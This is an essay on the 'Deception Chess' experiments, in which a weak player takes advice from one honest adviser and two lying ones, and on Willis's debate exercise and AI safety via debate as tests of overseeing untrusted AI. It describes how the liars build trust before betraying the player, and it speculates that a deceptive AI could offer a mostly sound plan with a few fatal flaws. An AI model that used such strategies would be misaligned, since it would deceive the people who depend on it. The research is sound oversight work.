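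Advice can be more useful when experts can prove what they say. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied experts who can withhold facts but whose claims the decision maker can verify. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the experts want may need only one of them, because they can infer that withheld facts are unfavorable to that expert. Competition between experts is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated decision maker, though it can be if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full disclosure in these models is that at least one expert wants the truth known, whatever it is.

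Adding an honest chess adviser to a group of liars meets that condition, because the honest adviser always wants the advisee to know the truth. But most truths about a chess position are too complicated for a weak player to verify. An adviser can show such a player that a move wins a queen, but may not be able to prove that a quiet pawn move is best.

Cheap-talk models also assume that the decision maker knows each expert's bias. Someone who hears from a union and an employer, for example, can discount each account for that side's bias. A chess player whose two advisers recommend different moves knows that at least one may want the player to lose, but has to use the advice itself to work out which one.

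## Two games with one honest adviser and two liars

Some people hoped that AI systems would work out how to make later, more powerful systems safe, but they had no way to be sure that the AI's research would be correct or honest. In a 2023 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, suggested giving chess players advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether the players did better than usual.

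Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, wrote rules for the experiment and asked for volunteers. GreaterWrong's *Chess*, an index of forum posts about chess, dates the proposal to October 25, 2023. Zane published a report on the first game, *Deception Chess*, on November 3.

### The rules

Player A, the advisee, plays one game against player B, who is strong enough to beat A nearly every time. Three advisers, called the Cs, are strong enough to beat B nearly every time. One of them wants A to win and the other two want A to lose. The advisers can explain their moves, answer questions and criticize each other. A knows that two advisers are lying but not which two.

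One reader of the proposal suggested poker or backgammon instead of chess, expecting those games to be easier for the liars. Zane chose chess because luck matters too much in the other two. The experiment needs three levels of player, each of which reliably beats the one below, and chess has enough players to fill all three.

Advisers could not use chess engines. Zane wanted them to give A their own reasoning, or a lie that passed for it, and an adviser who repeats an engine's move often has to guess why the engine chose it. Readers disagreed about which side engines would help, since liars could use them to find deeper traps and the honest adviser could use them to expose those traps. One reader expected the honest adviser to gain more, because ordinary engines look for good moves and someone would have to modify them to look for convincing bad ones. The same reader thought engines would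 let advisers go into more detail, which is riskier for a liar, who has to make the details up.

Zane also preferred that the liars not plan together or know who the other liar was, since separate AI systems might not be able to identify each other either. The advisers could not play practice games to settle their disagreements, because nobody can fully test a plan for controlling AI before using it for real.

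Zane added the requirement that B be stronger than A. One reader guessed that it was meant to make a win by A meaningful, since beating a weaker player proves little. But the reader pointed out that losing to a weaker player would prove more, because if A would normally beat B and loses after taking advice, the liars have done real harm. The reader suggested running the experiment with both stronger and weaker opponents, perhaps without telling A which kind they faced.

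### Game 1: a win with the wrong adviser trusted

The first advisee was a volunteer named Alex. Zane was the honest adviser, and two other LessWrong users, Aphyer and AdamYedidia, were the liars. Someone outside the game assigned these roles at random and told the advisers privately.

In *Deception Chess*, Zane puts Alex at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. Zane wanted a larger gap, and no available opponent's strength fell neatly between the two. Zane settled on Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. The site rated it 1600, but Zane thought the site's ratings for its computer players were inflated and that 1200 to 1300 was more realistic.

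Under the Elo formula, a player rated 850 should score about 0.09 against one rated 1250, while an adviser rated 1550 should score about 0.85. If Alex had picked an adviser at random and obeyed that person for the whole game, he would have had a one-in-three chance of following the honest one. Assuming he always lost with a liar, his average score would have been 0.85/3, or about 0.28, which is about three times what he could expect alone.

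As Miller and colleagues warned in 2020, a player this much weaker than the opponent can gain by following advice blindly. Against an opponent of Alex's own strength, doing so would score at most 0.33, compared with 0.5 for playing alone.

The four players talked in a group chat, where Alex posted a screenshot after each move. They had three hours and used about two and a half. Komodo replied within seconds, so Alex's side used almost all of that time.

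Both liars began with good advice because they didn't want to reveal themselves early, and they knew the opening better than Zane did. Alex, playing White, was soon a pawn ahead. On move 7, Adam recommended the bishop move Bb5, which the others thought too risky. He later suspected that this had given him away. An engine rated Bb5 about as highly as the move Alex played, so if the advice did make Alex suspicious of Adam, his suspicion was correct but the move didn't justify it.

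Adam did more damage with 17. d6, which pushed a pawn deep into Black's side of the board. Zane saw that White would do well after two of the possible replies and raised no objection. But Black played 17... b6, attacking the bishop that protected the pawn. According to later engine analysis, White should have retreated the bishop and let the pawn go. Zane instead recommended pushing the pawn again, to d7, and Alex did so. Black eventually surrounded the pawn and captured it, although Alex won a pawn back two moves later.

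Zane, the honest adviser, did not object to Adam's bad suggestion, 17. d6, and then made a poor one too, 18. d7. An advisee who kept a record of whose suggestions turned out badly would have counted one against Zane as well as Adam.

The argument on move 21 was even more misleading. Zane recommended moving the queen to d5, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer also believed this was the best move, and so tried to talk Alex out of it by claiming that Black might trap the queen there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex chose the more cautious 21. Qd3.

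The danger Aphyer had made up turned out to be real. After 21. Qd5, Black could have played 21... Be3+ 22. Kh1 Bd4, putting a bishop directly behind the queen. White's own pawns already blocked the queen's other ways back. Aphyer wrote afterwards that the advice had rescued Alex from "a potentially game-losing blunder." It had also steered Alex to the best move and led him to trust Aphyer, who was one of the liars.

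On move 30, Zane gave sound advice, but nobody believed it. White had a pawn on f6, and Zane wanted to push it to f7, sacrificing it to trade pieces and reach an endgame that Zane considered easily won. A liar might propose the same kind of sacrifice. The others objected, and Alex moved his queen to c6 instead. One move later he pushed the pawn to f7, and this time it won Black's queen for a rook.

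By then Komodo's position was collapsing. It had weakened the squares around its king on move 26 and given away a pawn for nothing on move 28. Adam admitted that he was a liar and resigned on Black's behalf, and Aphyer resigned soon afterwards in a private message to Zane. Zane told Alex only that the other liar had resigned, then asked him which of the two remaining advisers had been honest. Alex gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer, who was actually the second liar.

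### Judging moves instead of advisers

Alex wrote that he tried to judge whether each move was good or bad, and did not test the advisers to find out who was lying. But when a move left him in a bad position, as 17. d6 had, he noted who had recommended it. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and he avoided positions that looked risky, however strongly the advisers recommended them.

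Alex believed he had played only moves that at least one adviser had suggested. The advice gave him a short list of candidates, many of which he recognized as good but would not have found himself. He found it much easier to compare the resulting positions than to think of a strong move. The plan to have AI do safety research similarly assumes that people can recognize good research they couldn't have produced. Alex thought his experience was consistent with this assumption but doubted that the result would hold for a larger gap in ability.

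Waiting for all three advisers to agree makes sense when two of them are lying, because any two who agree may be the liars. When all three agree, the honest adviser, who wants the advisee to win, also thinks the move is good. The honest adviser can still be wrong, as Zane was in letting 17. d6 pass. The honest adviser and a liar can also agree on a bad move, as Zane and Adam did on 21. Qd5, where following the majority would have risked losing the queen.

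Judging moves also protects the advisee from some of the damage that misplaced trust can do. If Alex had decided early that Aphyer was honest and then obeyed Aphyer without thinking, Aphyer could have ended the game with one bad suggestion. Alex's habit of comparing positions gave him some chance of rejecting it. In a related study of language models choosing chess moves in teams, Le Mercier and colleagues found that asking the members to scrutinize one another tended to backfire.

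But Alex's opinion of the advisers still had some influence on his decisions. Aphyer recalled a turn when Adam and Zane both recommended the same move. Aphyer called it fine but mentioned another that might be slightly better, and Alex played Aphyer's move without announcing it first or asking the other two about it. Zane also attributes Alex's choice on move 21 to trust in Aphyer, while Alex attributes it to caution. Both could be true, since a warning about a trapped queen would sway a cautious player, especially if it came from someone he trusted.

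Aphyer planned to give almost entirely honest advice, build trust and betray Alex later. Aphyer did gain Alex's trust, but overestimated Komodo and waited too long, so the game was effectively over before any serious sabotage. Aphyer did steer Alex toward some slightly weaker moves, but thought Adam's more aggressive approach had done more harm. Aphyer thought a successful betrayal would have been quite likely if Komodo had held out for another 15 moves.

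We can't tell whether Alex would have seen that betrayal coming. His method worked against the bad advice he received, but his most trusted adviser never tested it by suggesting a well-timed blunder. Because he finished the game trusting a liar, a second game with the same advisers would have been riskier for him.

### The advisers' difficulties

Late in the game, Adam suggested moving the king to h1, which everyone, including Alex, thought was terrible. Adam later explained that he felt unable to back down, a problem many liars would face. Nobody had shown him a specific reply that refuted the move, and an honest adviser who believed in it would not have changed their mind just because a much weaker player and two advisers they knew were lying disliked it. So Adam kept recommending Kh1 until it became a running joke. He doubted that this made much difference, since Alex already barely trusted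 him.

A reader suggested that Adam could have said he still liked Kh1 but that another move would be acceptable. An honest adviser might say the same to someone who keeps refusing good advice, so the remark would not have exposed him. It would also have let him stop drawing attention to a bad idea.

Zane had the opposite problem: he was right about 30. f7, but it had not helped. He wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back suspicious-looking moves and recommend ones the advisee is more likely to accept. Miller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about honest oracles three years earlier. Zane also saw the danger in an adviser deciding not to be completely honest for the advisee's good.

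The adviser might avoid this conflict by explaining it, as another reader proposed. Zane could have told Alex that f7 was probably best but would look suspicious, and recommended a second move for that reason. Alex would have received Zane's true opinion and a move he could accept. However, the second move would still need to be nearly as good as the first, and a liar could use the same explanation to present a bad second move as a compromise.

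Aphyer admitted playing the liar too badly for us to learn much from the game about a superhuman AI. Zane worried that a real AI would have many more opportunities to deceive people than Aphyer and Adam had used, and that a single success might be enough. Zane still found the win somewhat hopeful.

### Game 2: a liar spotted and a queen lost

The second advisee, Max, was new to chess. His three advisers, Conor, Blake and Henri, were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest and the other two were liars. The opponent was Komodo 10, which the site rated 1400, though Zane again thought this rating was somewhat inflated. Like Alex, Max had three hours, and the discussion again took place in a group chat.

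Max wasn't used to chess notation. On his second move, he moved his bishop to f5 while the advisers were suggesting a pawn or knight move, which Zane thought was probably a misunderstanding. On move 15, the advisers told him to play h6, but he moved the wrong pawn, to g6. A pawn on h6 would have guarded the square g5, where White's queen moved two turns later.

None of this had ruined Max's game. Komodo blundered a pawn on move 5, and Blake, one of the liars, encouraged Max to take it. On move 14, Conor persuaded Max to bring out a bishop before following Blake and Henri's plan to attack another pawn. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended trading queens, which would have simplified the position for a beginner with an extra pawn. Blake and Henri recommended moving a knight to g4 instead, and Max did so. One move later he followed Conor's advice again.

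By move 22, Max was three pawns ahead with the other pieces even. His knight had just captured a pawn on c2 with check, and White's king had moved to d1. Blake told Max to use the knight to take the rook on a1. But White's queen was right next to Max's undefended queen, so if he took the rook, White would take his queen.

Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max could have moved the knight back to e3, which would have given check, protected his queen and attacked White's other rook. But he thought he was running out of time and took the rook immediately. White captured the queen and delivered checkmate on move 34.

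22... Nxa1 was close to ideal advice for a liar to give. A beginner could see that it won a rook at once, but the harm came a move later. A stronger player would have noticed the attack on the queen before Conor could point it out.

Zane blamed the loss mainly on lack of time. Max often felt unable to think for long because he was afraid of running out of time later, and he made the most important decision of his game in a hurry. Yet the game took only a little over two hours and he finished with most of an hour unused, so his fear of running out did more harm than the time limit. A player who expects many more moves has to save time for them, and a beginner has trouble recognizing which decisions deserve the most time.

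Zane also noticed that the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max. They had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for Conor to show why his suggestions were better.

### Knowing who lies and knowing what to play

After the game, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. When Zane told him there were two, he correctly named Henri as the other, with 90% confidence. Alex had been 70% confident in the wrong person. Although Max identified the advisers better than Alex did, Max lost and Alex won.

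Max gave his opinion of Blake after the game, so it doesn't show that he knew Blake was lying when he followed Blake's advice. We don't know how sure he was before move 22. The loss of the queen may have convinced him, in which case he learned that Blake was a liar too late for it to help.

His taking the rook suggests that he either wasn't yet sure Blake was lying or had no time to use what he knew. He believed there was only one liar, so if it was Blake, Conor had to be honest, and Conor was telling him that the move was a disaster.

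Max's mistaken belief about the number of liars could also have hurt him earlier. If only one of the three advisers had been lying, any move that two of them recommended would have had the support of at least one honest adviser, so Max would have had good reason to side with Blake and Henri against Conor on move 17. But because there were two liars, who could both back the same bad move, Blake and Henri's agreement was very weak evidence that their move was good.

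Catching a liar gives the advisee only limited help, even if the advisee knows the rules. At the start, each adviser has a one-in-three chance of being honest. Once the advisee is certain about one liar, each of the others has a one-in-two chance, so when those two disagree, the advisee still has only an even chance of picking the honest one. Catching a liar also doesn't show that a particular move is bad. Blake was right about the pawn on move 5, and Aphyer was right about the queen in the first game. A player who always did the opposite of what a liar recommended would have rejected both.

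Identifying the honest adviser helps more, but how much depends on that adviser's skill. Max would have kept his queen by following Conor's advice on move 22, but Alex might have lost his by following Zane's on move 21. To choose well, an advisee has to judge both the adviser and the move, and good judgement of one can make up for a mistake about the other. Alex judged positions well enough to make up for his mistake about Aphyer. Max knew too little chess to see the danger himself, so he depended much more on working out in time whom to believe.

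The two abilities therefore need separate measurements. The result of the game shows whether the advisee chose well enough to win, and guesses about the advisers show whether the advisee knew whom to trust. If the advisee recorded those guesses before every move, we could also see whether Max distrusted Blake before taking the rook, and when Alex began to trust Aphyer. In the first game, Zane forgot to tell the others that there would be a question about the liars, and Adam gave himself away before Alex could answer it.

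### Was the beginner's confusion part of the test?

Zane described Max's trouble with notation and rules, along with the short time limit, as confounders, outside factors that made the result harder to interpret. A reader objected that these were some of the things the experiment should measure. This disagreement determines whether the second game counts as evidence that liars can defeat a beginner.

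The reader thinks a person who asks AI for help with a problem far beyond their understanding will be confused about much more than whether the AI is honest. AI safety researchers already make mistakes in their code and algebra, and such mistakes could ruin a project even if every adviser were honest. A good adviser should expect and prevent them, so an experiment should test how well experts can do this for someone who knows far less.

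Liars can also make ordinary confusion harder to clear up. Three honest advisers could stop the game after the first misunderstanding and spend a few minutes explaining notation. With liars in the group, the advisee might suspect a trick, or an honest adviser might not suggest a pause for fear of looking suspicious. The reader argued that this, if it happened, would be a useful finding about advice from untrusted experts. In the actual game, both Conor and Zane explained some of the notation, so distrust did not prevent all such help.

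Another reader replied that nearly every legal move in a typical chess position is terrible, so a beginner who keeps misreading instructions will probably lose even if all the advisers are honest. Losing that way wouldn't be evidence about deception. The reader compared the experiment to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. The reader argued that the experiment should require some basic competence, because nobody would put her in charge of making AI safe, however good her advisers were.

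The first reader doubted that the grandmother was a bad example. People might understand the skills needed to control a superintelligent AI about as well as she understands programming. If so, a complete beginner would be a better model of our position than an experienced player like Alex. The reader suggested running the experiment with programming instead of chess.

Zane sided with those who thought the confusion had spoiled the test. People trying to make AI safe may not know which actions will achieve their goal, but they know what the goal is. A chess player who misreads the instructions or misunderstands the rules has a more basic problem. Zane conceded that the short time limit was part of the design and that "confounder" was probably the wrong word for it.

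The moves of the game weaken the claim that trouble with notation decided the result. Max misread or misunderstood at least two suggestions but was still three pawns ahead on move 22. He then lost his queen by playing a move he had intended to play. The notation problems may have cost him time and added to his anxiety about the clock, but they were not the reason the knight ended up on a1. His misunderstanding about the number of liars could have done more harm, because that number affects how he should interpret every disagreement between the advisers.

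That misunderstanding is also the hardest part of the confusion to defend as realistic. A test could reasonably leave players unsure how many advisers are hostile, because people who consult several AI systems won't know that either. Max, however, believed the wrong number, even though the game's rules were supposed to give him the right one. The organizer could have corrected him with one sentence before the first move.

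Both sides could have learned more from games in which Max had three honest advisers. If he still lost most of them, confusion and inexperience would be enough to explain his defeat, but if he usually won, the liars would be the likelier cause. A volunteer had proposed this comparison before either game took place, because even honest experts may favor different plans, and an advisee who takes one move from each can end up with no plan.

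Zane never ran the comparison. A Chess.com user who was recruiting for the games wrote in *Deception Chess* that few people had signed up, especially few who were good enough to be advisers. The user later reported that the organizer had cancelled the experiment. Zane later wrote that the experiment had never got beyond two games, and suggested that language models with access to chess programs of different strengths could now play all five roles.

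## Written arguments over a single chess position

Each of Zane's two games took at least four people more than two hours and produced one result. Another LessWrong user suggested testing isolated positions instead, and then built an exercise that people could do alone. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) posted two chess positions with arguments for competing moves. Willis wrote all the arguments but attributed them to four "AIs".

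The exercise was meant for players rated below about 1500 by FIDE or 1700 on Chess.com. Willis asked them to consider each position as they would in a serious game, without using an engine and preferably without moving the pieces. They were to post their move and some information about their chess ability, if possible before looking at anyone else's answer.

### The fixed debate

In the first position, Black could exchange queens at once with ...Qxb5 or move the queen to c5. (The dots mark a move by Black.) An honest adviser recommended ...Qc5, and a hostile one recommended ...Qxb5. Each adviser argued for its move, replied to the other's argument, and then answered the other's reply. Readers saw all six statements but could not ask questions.

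The honest adviser wanted to drive White's queen away with the pawn move ...c6 and then put a bishop on b3. The hostile adviser argued that this was too slow. After the exchange on b5, White would have two pawns on the same column, which is usually a weakness, and Black's knight would get an excellent square on c5.

Five readers chose a move or leaned toward one:

| Reader's rating | Choice | Main reason |
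|---|---|---|
| 2100, US Chess Federation | ...Qxb5 | It looked natural, and ...Qc5 looked artificial |
| 1900, Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | White's pawns looked weak and Black's position solid |
| About 1450, Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | The honest adviser's analysis seemed deceptive |
| About 1400, Chess.com | ...Qc5 | The hostile adviser ignored one of White's replies |
| Not given | ...Qc5 | ...Qxb5 looked more like a human's move |

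The two strongest players, both above the level the exercise was meant for, sided with the liar. They were right that Black stands well after ...Qxb5, but the question was whether ...Qc5 was better. Willis had played through some variations after ...Qxb5 and thought White could probably hold a draw, while ...Qc5 kept a decent advantage for Black. The honest adviser's objections to ...Qxb5 were Willis's real opinion, but the player rated 2100 dismissed them as nonsense.

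That player also hadn't noticed that a bishop on b3 would attack White's pawn on a4, which was partly why ...Qc5 was strong. The honest adviser mentioned this only in its last statement, after a very long line of moves.

The player rated about 1450 trusted the honest adviser at first but ended up rejecting it. The player had found a good answer, ...Bc4, to one of White's replies, and became suspicious when the honest adviser overlooked it and gave a longer, more confusing line. It also seemed to the player that White could simply capture a knight on a6. Stockfish later showed that ...Bc4 was indeed the best answer, but that the capture would have allowed checkmate in two moves.

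The reader spent 20 to 25 minutes on the position, and much of that effort went into checking the honest adviser. By the time the reader became suspicious, they were too tired to check the liar as carefully. Reading the honest adviser's case first may therefore have helped the liar.

Willis admitted that the position was a poor choice because the two moves were too close in strength. Even the liar's move left Black better off. Before reading any advice, the 1450 player had wanted to play ...Nc5, which was probably weaker than both suggestions, so the liar's advice was probably still an improvement for this player. The fixed debate shows that readers could prefer a liar's case, but not that following it would have made them lose the game.

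### Cross-examining both advisers

Much more was at stake in the second position, and readers could question the advisers. Willis said only that at least one adviser was deceptive, so readers couldn't assume that the other was honest. Each adviser answered the questions it was asked but did not respond to its rival's answers. The honest adviser could therefore challenge the liar's false claims only when a reader raised the subject.

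White was to move. The honest adviser recommended h3, which protected the pawn on g4 and prepared to push it to g5 later. The liar recommended h4, planning g5 on the next move, and said that White had to act immediately. If Black replied by capturing the g4 pawn, the liar claimed, White would win material:

1. h4 fxg4 2. Bh7+ Kh8 3. Ng6+ Kxh7 4. Nxf8+ Kg8 5. Nxe6

After Black recaptures on e6, White has a rook for a knight and a pawn. That is normally a good trade.

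The 1450 player took up the challenge and questioned both advisers at length. While playing out possible continuations, the player reached a position with White's pawn already on h4 and asked the honest adviser about it. The adviser truthfully said the position was good for White. This answer made h4 look safer than it was, because Black didn't have to let White reach that position.

The reader asked the liar whether White's king would be too exposed if Black answered h4 with ...Ne4, and whether Black's queen could capture the pawn on h4. The liar reassured the reader on both points. The reader then asked how Black could equalize if White played h3 instead, but put this question to the liar as well. The liar described a plausible defense beginning with ...Ne4. Willis later explained that White could simply exchange that knight and reach winning endgames.

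Next the reader bluffed, claiming to trust neither adviser and to be choosing between two other moves, g5 and Kh1. Both advisers had to say quickly which was better. The liar preferred g5 and the honest adviser leaned toward Kh1, but they gave the same sample line for g5 and agreed that it led to equality. The liar could answer truthfully without exposing h4.

Willis, who was playing both advisers, suspected the bluff. The reader later thought that such a threat could be made credible to real AI systems by announcing that a random number generator would decide whether to carry it out.

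The honest adviser did give a valuable clue in answering the bluff, warning that after Kh1, Black could capture on g4 and allow the same sequence of checks and captures that the liar had used to defend h4. White would win material, but Black would stand slightly better because the position was blocked and Black's remaining knight was very strong. The obvious next question was what would happen if Black captured on g4 after h4, but the reader never asked the honest adviser this.

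The reader chose h4, with about 75% confidence in the liar. Willis then revealed the engine evaluations, which were +2 for White after h3 and −2 after h4. By the Lichess formula, playing h4 instead of h3 lowers White's winning percentage from about 68% to 32%. Either move in the bluff would have kept the game level, so the reader would have done better to carry it out.

Before learning the answer, the reader thought more questions could raise this confidence to about 85%, but afterwards wrote of being "way overconfident". One wrong answer is weak evidence of overconfidence, since someone who is 75% sure should be wrong a quarter of the time. The gap in the questioning is better evidence, because the reader checked h4 carefully against ...Ne4 but accepted the liar's word about the capture that refuted h4.

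Willis thought that asking the honest adviser about the capture, or about ...Ne4 after h3, would have exposed the disagreement. But the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe, and might not have been able to check the disputed claim. Even with Stockfish's help, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning after six moves by each side, and doubted there had been any realistic chance of finding the mistake.

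The 1400 player also leaned toward the honest adviser in this position, partly because the liar's initial argument didn't consider the queen's capture on h4. That omission had little to do with the flaw in the liar's advice, since the capture that refuted h4 was ...fxg4, which the liar had discussed.

### Long lines and general principles

The advisers in the fixed debate devoted much of their text to one variation. The liar's line lasted twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and ended with a white knight attacking a bishop and a rook at once. The honest adviser objected that the liar had stopped too early. It continued the line to move nineteen, where it said Black would reach a winning endgame, and accused the liar of hiding behind complexity.

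The objection was fair, but few of the intended readers could check it. The 1900 player didn't try to replay the line and doubted it mattered, because White had so many other options. The 1450 player said it was impossible to rule out hidden traps once a line went three or more moves deep. After that, the reader had to choose the more persuasive adviser, knowing that the other might be telling the truth but explaining it badly.

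Willis concluded that arguments over tactical lines wouldn't settle such disputes, because there are too many possible continuations. But a position's value depends on concrete lines, which an adviser who argues only from general principles leaves out. Willis also suspected that both sides could argue from principles equally well.

The second position supports that suspicion. The liar claimed that h4 could give White an attack and an excellent knight against Black's bad bishop (a bishop restricted by its own pawns). Willis also relied on Black's bad bishop to explain why h3 was winning. The principle was sound, but a reader couldn't use it to decide which pawn to move.

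Shorter lines would be easier to check, but the advisers would need more of them to cover the opponent's replies. Willis had left out some replies to keep the text from getting too long, including White's knight recapture on b5 in the first position. The 2100 player found it strange that neither adviser mentioned this move, and the 1400 player counted the omission against the liar. One reader suggested a longer debate with less depth, but this might not be enough either, and people would have to read more.

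Max's advisers in Zane's second game faced a similar problem with a beginner who could follow only a move or two. One commenter on that game argued that this makes debate a poor safety technique, because a sufficiently weak judge can follow only general rules, and both debaters can appeal to them. Willis's exercise is too small to establish this. The same person wrote both sides and admitted that the explanations needed to be more persuasive. Later debate experiments measured judges' accuracy over many questions.

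### Single positions against whole games

A reader who spends 25 minutes on each position could judge six in the two and a half hours that Alex's game took. An engine can evaluate each choice immediately, so the result doesn't depend on whether the opponent later blunders, as Komodo did. Single positions also make better use of the liars. Willis pointed out that most games contain only a few critical positions, so a liar who waits for them might lie on only three moves in a whole game.

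The choice of positions affects how much a single move reveals about an adviser's skill. One LessWrong commenter estimated that chess ratings span about ten levels that can be told apart reasonably well. If a game consisted of 30 independent and equally important moves, a single move would distinguish fewer than two levels, because ten divided by the square root of 30 is about 1.8. But if a few moves decide most games, an adviser's choice in one of those positions could reveal nearly as much as a whole game.

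Willis's readers saw arguments about a single position, so they couldn't judge advisers by their earlier advice. In *Deception Chess*, Alex could note who had recommended the move that got him into trouble and use this later. One reader of Zane's first report preferred the single-position format, arguing that people relying on AI may not get to learn which advisers are honest by seeing how their suggestions turn out. Zane saw some realism in the longer game because liars must often tell the truth to avoid detection, and a deceptive AI might likewise offer a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws.

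Single positions therefore test whether an advisee can recognize a bad argument, but not whether a liar can build trust and choose the right moment to betray it.

Zane planned to use both formats. *Suggestions for chess puzzles* credits Willis with the idea of isolated positions and sets out what they should be like:

- One move must be strictly better than all the others, and ideally decide the game.
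- Advisers rated around 2000 should almost always find it, while a weaker player should be entirely unable to.
- Most positions should turn on long-term considerations, because a concrete tactical solution is often easy to verify. A few tactical puzzles could be mixed in without labels.

The advisers would present their suggestions anonymously. Zane asked people to send puzzle ideas privately so that future advisees wouldn't see them.

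Willis's first position fails the first test, since both moves left Black better off. It may also fail the second, because the honest adviser missed the best reply in its own main line. The second position has a clear best move and a disastrous alternative. It depends on a tactic that the 1450 player could not verify, so tactical positions aren't always as easy to check as Zane feared. Avoiding tactical positions also has a drawback, because advisers arguing over long-term plans rely more on general principles that both sides can cite.

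One reply to Zane proposed endgame studies, composed positions in which one side must find a forced win or draw. These have definite answers, but most are so hard that even a 2000-rated adviser would struggle. The advisers could look up the solutions, but would then have to explain moves they might not have found themselves. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, which tests AI systems, similarly keeps only positions with a single best next move.

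A large difference between the moves isn't enough to make a good test. *A chess training app for imitation learning* describes an app that shows players two moves, usually one from a real game and one chosen by Stockfish, and aims for pairs that they will judge correctly 80% of the time. The median gap in winning chances is about 32 percentage points for players rated between 1200 and 1600 on the app's own scale, and 6.5 points for those rated between 2400 and 2800. One user complained that many of the bad moves simply lost a piece, and an advisee wouldn't need advice to reject those.

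The app gives beginners pairs of moves whose difference shows up in a shallow engine search. An advice experiment needs pairs with a large difference that only a deep search reveals, as with h3 and h4.

The way an experimenter chooses the moves can also give away the answer. The reader who guessed ...Qc5 in Willis's first position was 60% confident that an engine had found it, because ...Qxb5 felt like the move a person would play. The 2100 player noticed much the same thing but rejected ...Qc5 because it looked artificial. Willis had actually adapted the position from a book of chess exercises. The reader worried that a correct guess would invalidate the test if it came from thinking about how Willis had designed the puzzle. The reader also gave a chess argument for ...Qc5, but it overlooked one of Black's defenses.

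Offering only two moves also hides the other moves available. Chris Land, a chess master who volunteered for Zane's games, sometimes shows students a position and asks which of three moves is best. They compare the three and miss a fourth that gives checkmate at once. A liar could exploit this by recommending a weak move over even weaker ones. The commit-first check that Miller and colleagues proposed would help detect this.

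## Debate as a way to settle disputes between advisers

A player who can't tell whether h3 or h4 is the better move may still recognize a won position a few moves later. The debate proposal of Irving and colleagues relies on this. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

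"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater has to answer the other's last point, rather than list everything that matters about the two places. A debater who changes their answer halfway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

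Debaters choose their own answers, and both may defend the same one. They try to win the debate, whereas a hostile chess adviser tries to make the advisee lose the game. If honest answers win more often, training should make debaters more honest, but a hostile adviser's aim will stay the same no matter how many arguments it loses. Experimenters who order one debater to lie are testing whether honest answers do win more often.

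### One line through the tree

A debate over Max's mistake on move 22 of Zane's second game would have been very short. After Blake recommended taking the rook, Conor would have named White's best reply, capturing Max's queen. Blake would then have had to name a good answer for Black, but Black couldn't recapture because nothing defended the queen. Max would only have had to count the pieces in the final position to see that he had won a rook and lost a queen, which is worth nearly two rooks.

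Most disputes take longer. Suppose each side has 35 legal moves per turn, a common estimate for chess, and the dispute lasts ten turns, five for each side. That gives 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15, possible lines. A judge who examined one line per second would need about 87 million years to examine them all. In a debate, the judge sees a single line of ten moves and examines only the last position.

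One line of argument can represent the rest because each debater could have chosen any other move. If a strong debater picks the best defense it can find and still loses, its other defenses were probably no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is likely the better player.

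Debaters have to choose their replies very reliably. Suppose an honest debater must find five correct replies, finds each one 95% of the time, and loses after any mistake. It will win only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the debates it should win.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem about an idealized judge. They replace the human with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only questions it can solve within that limit. If one expert gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku puzzles. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

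The class includes the question of who wins a game with a limited number of turns. White can force a win if there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a next move for White, and so on until White wins. A debate has the same structure, with one debater choosing the "there is" moves and the other choosing the "for every" moves.

The method also works on questions that aren't games. Suppose a liar claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above it, so the liar must misstate at least one of them to reach 169. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the liar to split it the same way. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and whether that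 last number is prime.

However, the honest debater has to know the right count for every range, which takes enormous computing power when the numbers are large. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In practice, the debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

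The theorem also assumes that the judge can assess the end point, but in chess the judge often cannot. Willis's liar, for example, ended the line after h4 with White ahead in material, although Black was winning. The honest adviser would have had to continue the line until a weak player could see Black's advantage.

If the debaters run out of turns before settling the dispute, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. The debaters could test such an admission by playing on, with one trying to force a result within the limit and the other trying to delay it. If the delay succeeds, the question was too deep for a debate of that length.

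*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models debates that are held before a weak judge and always end in disagreement. The judge has to choose between the two final answers and does little better than chance. But the model assumes that the judge is still close to guessing after hearing the arguments, while supporters of debate hope that a well-chosen line of argument will lead to an easier question.

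Debate can also help for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improves on a small image experiment from the 2018 paper. It argues that the opponent helps mostly by discouraging tricks that exploit the judge.

### Playing out a disputed move

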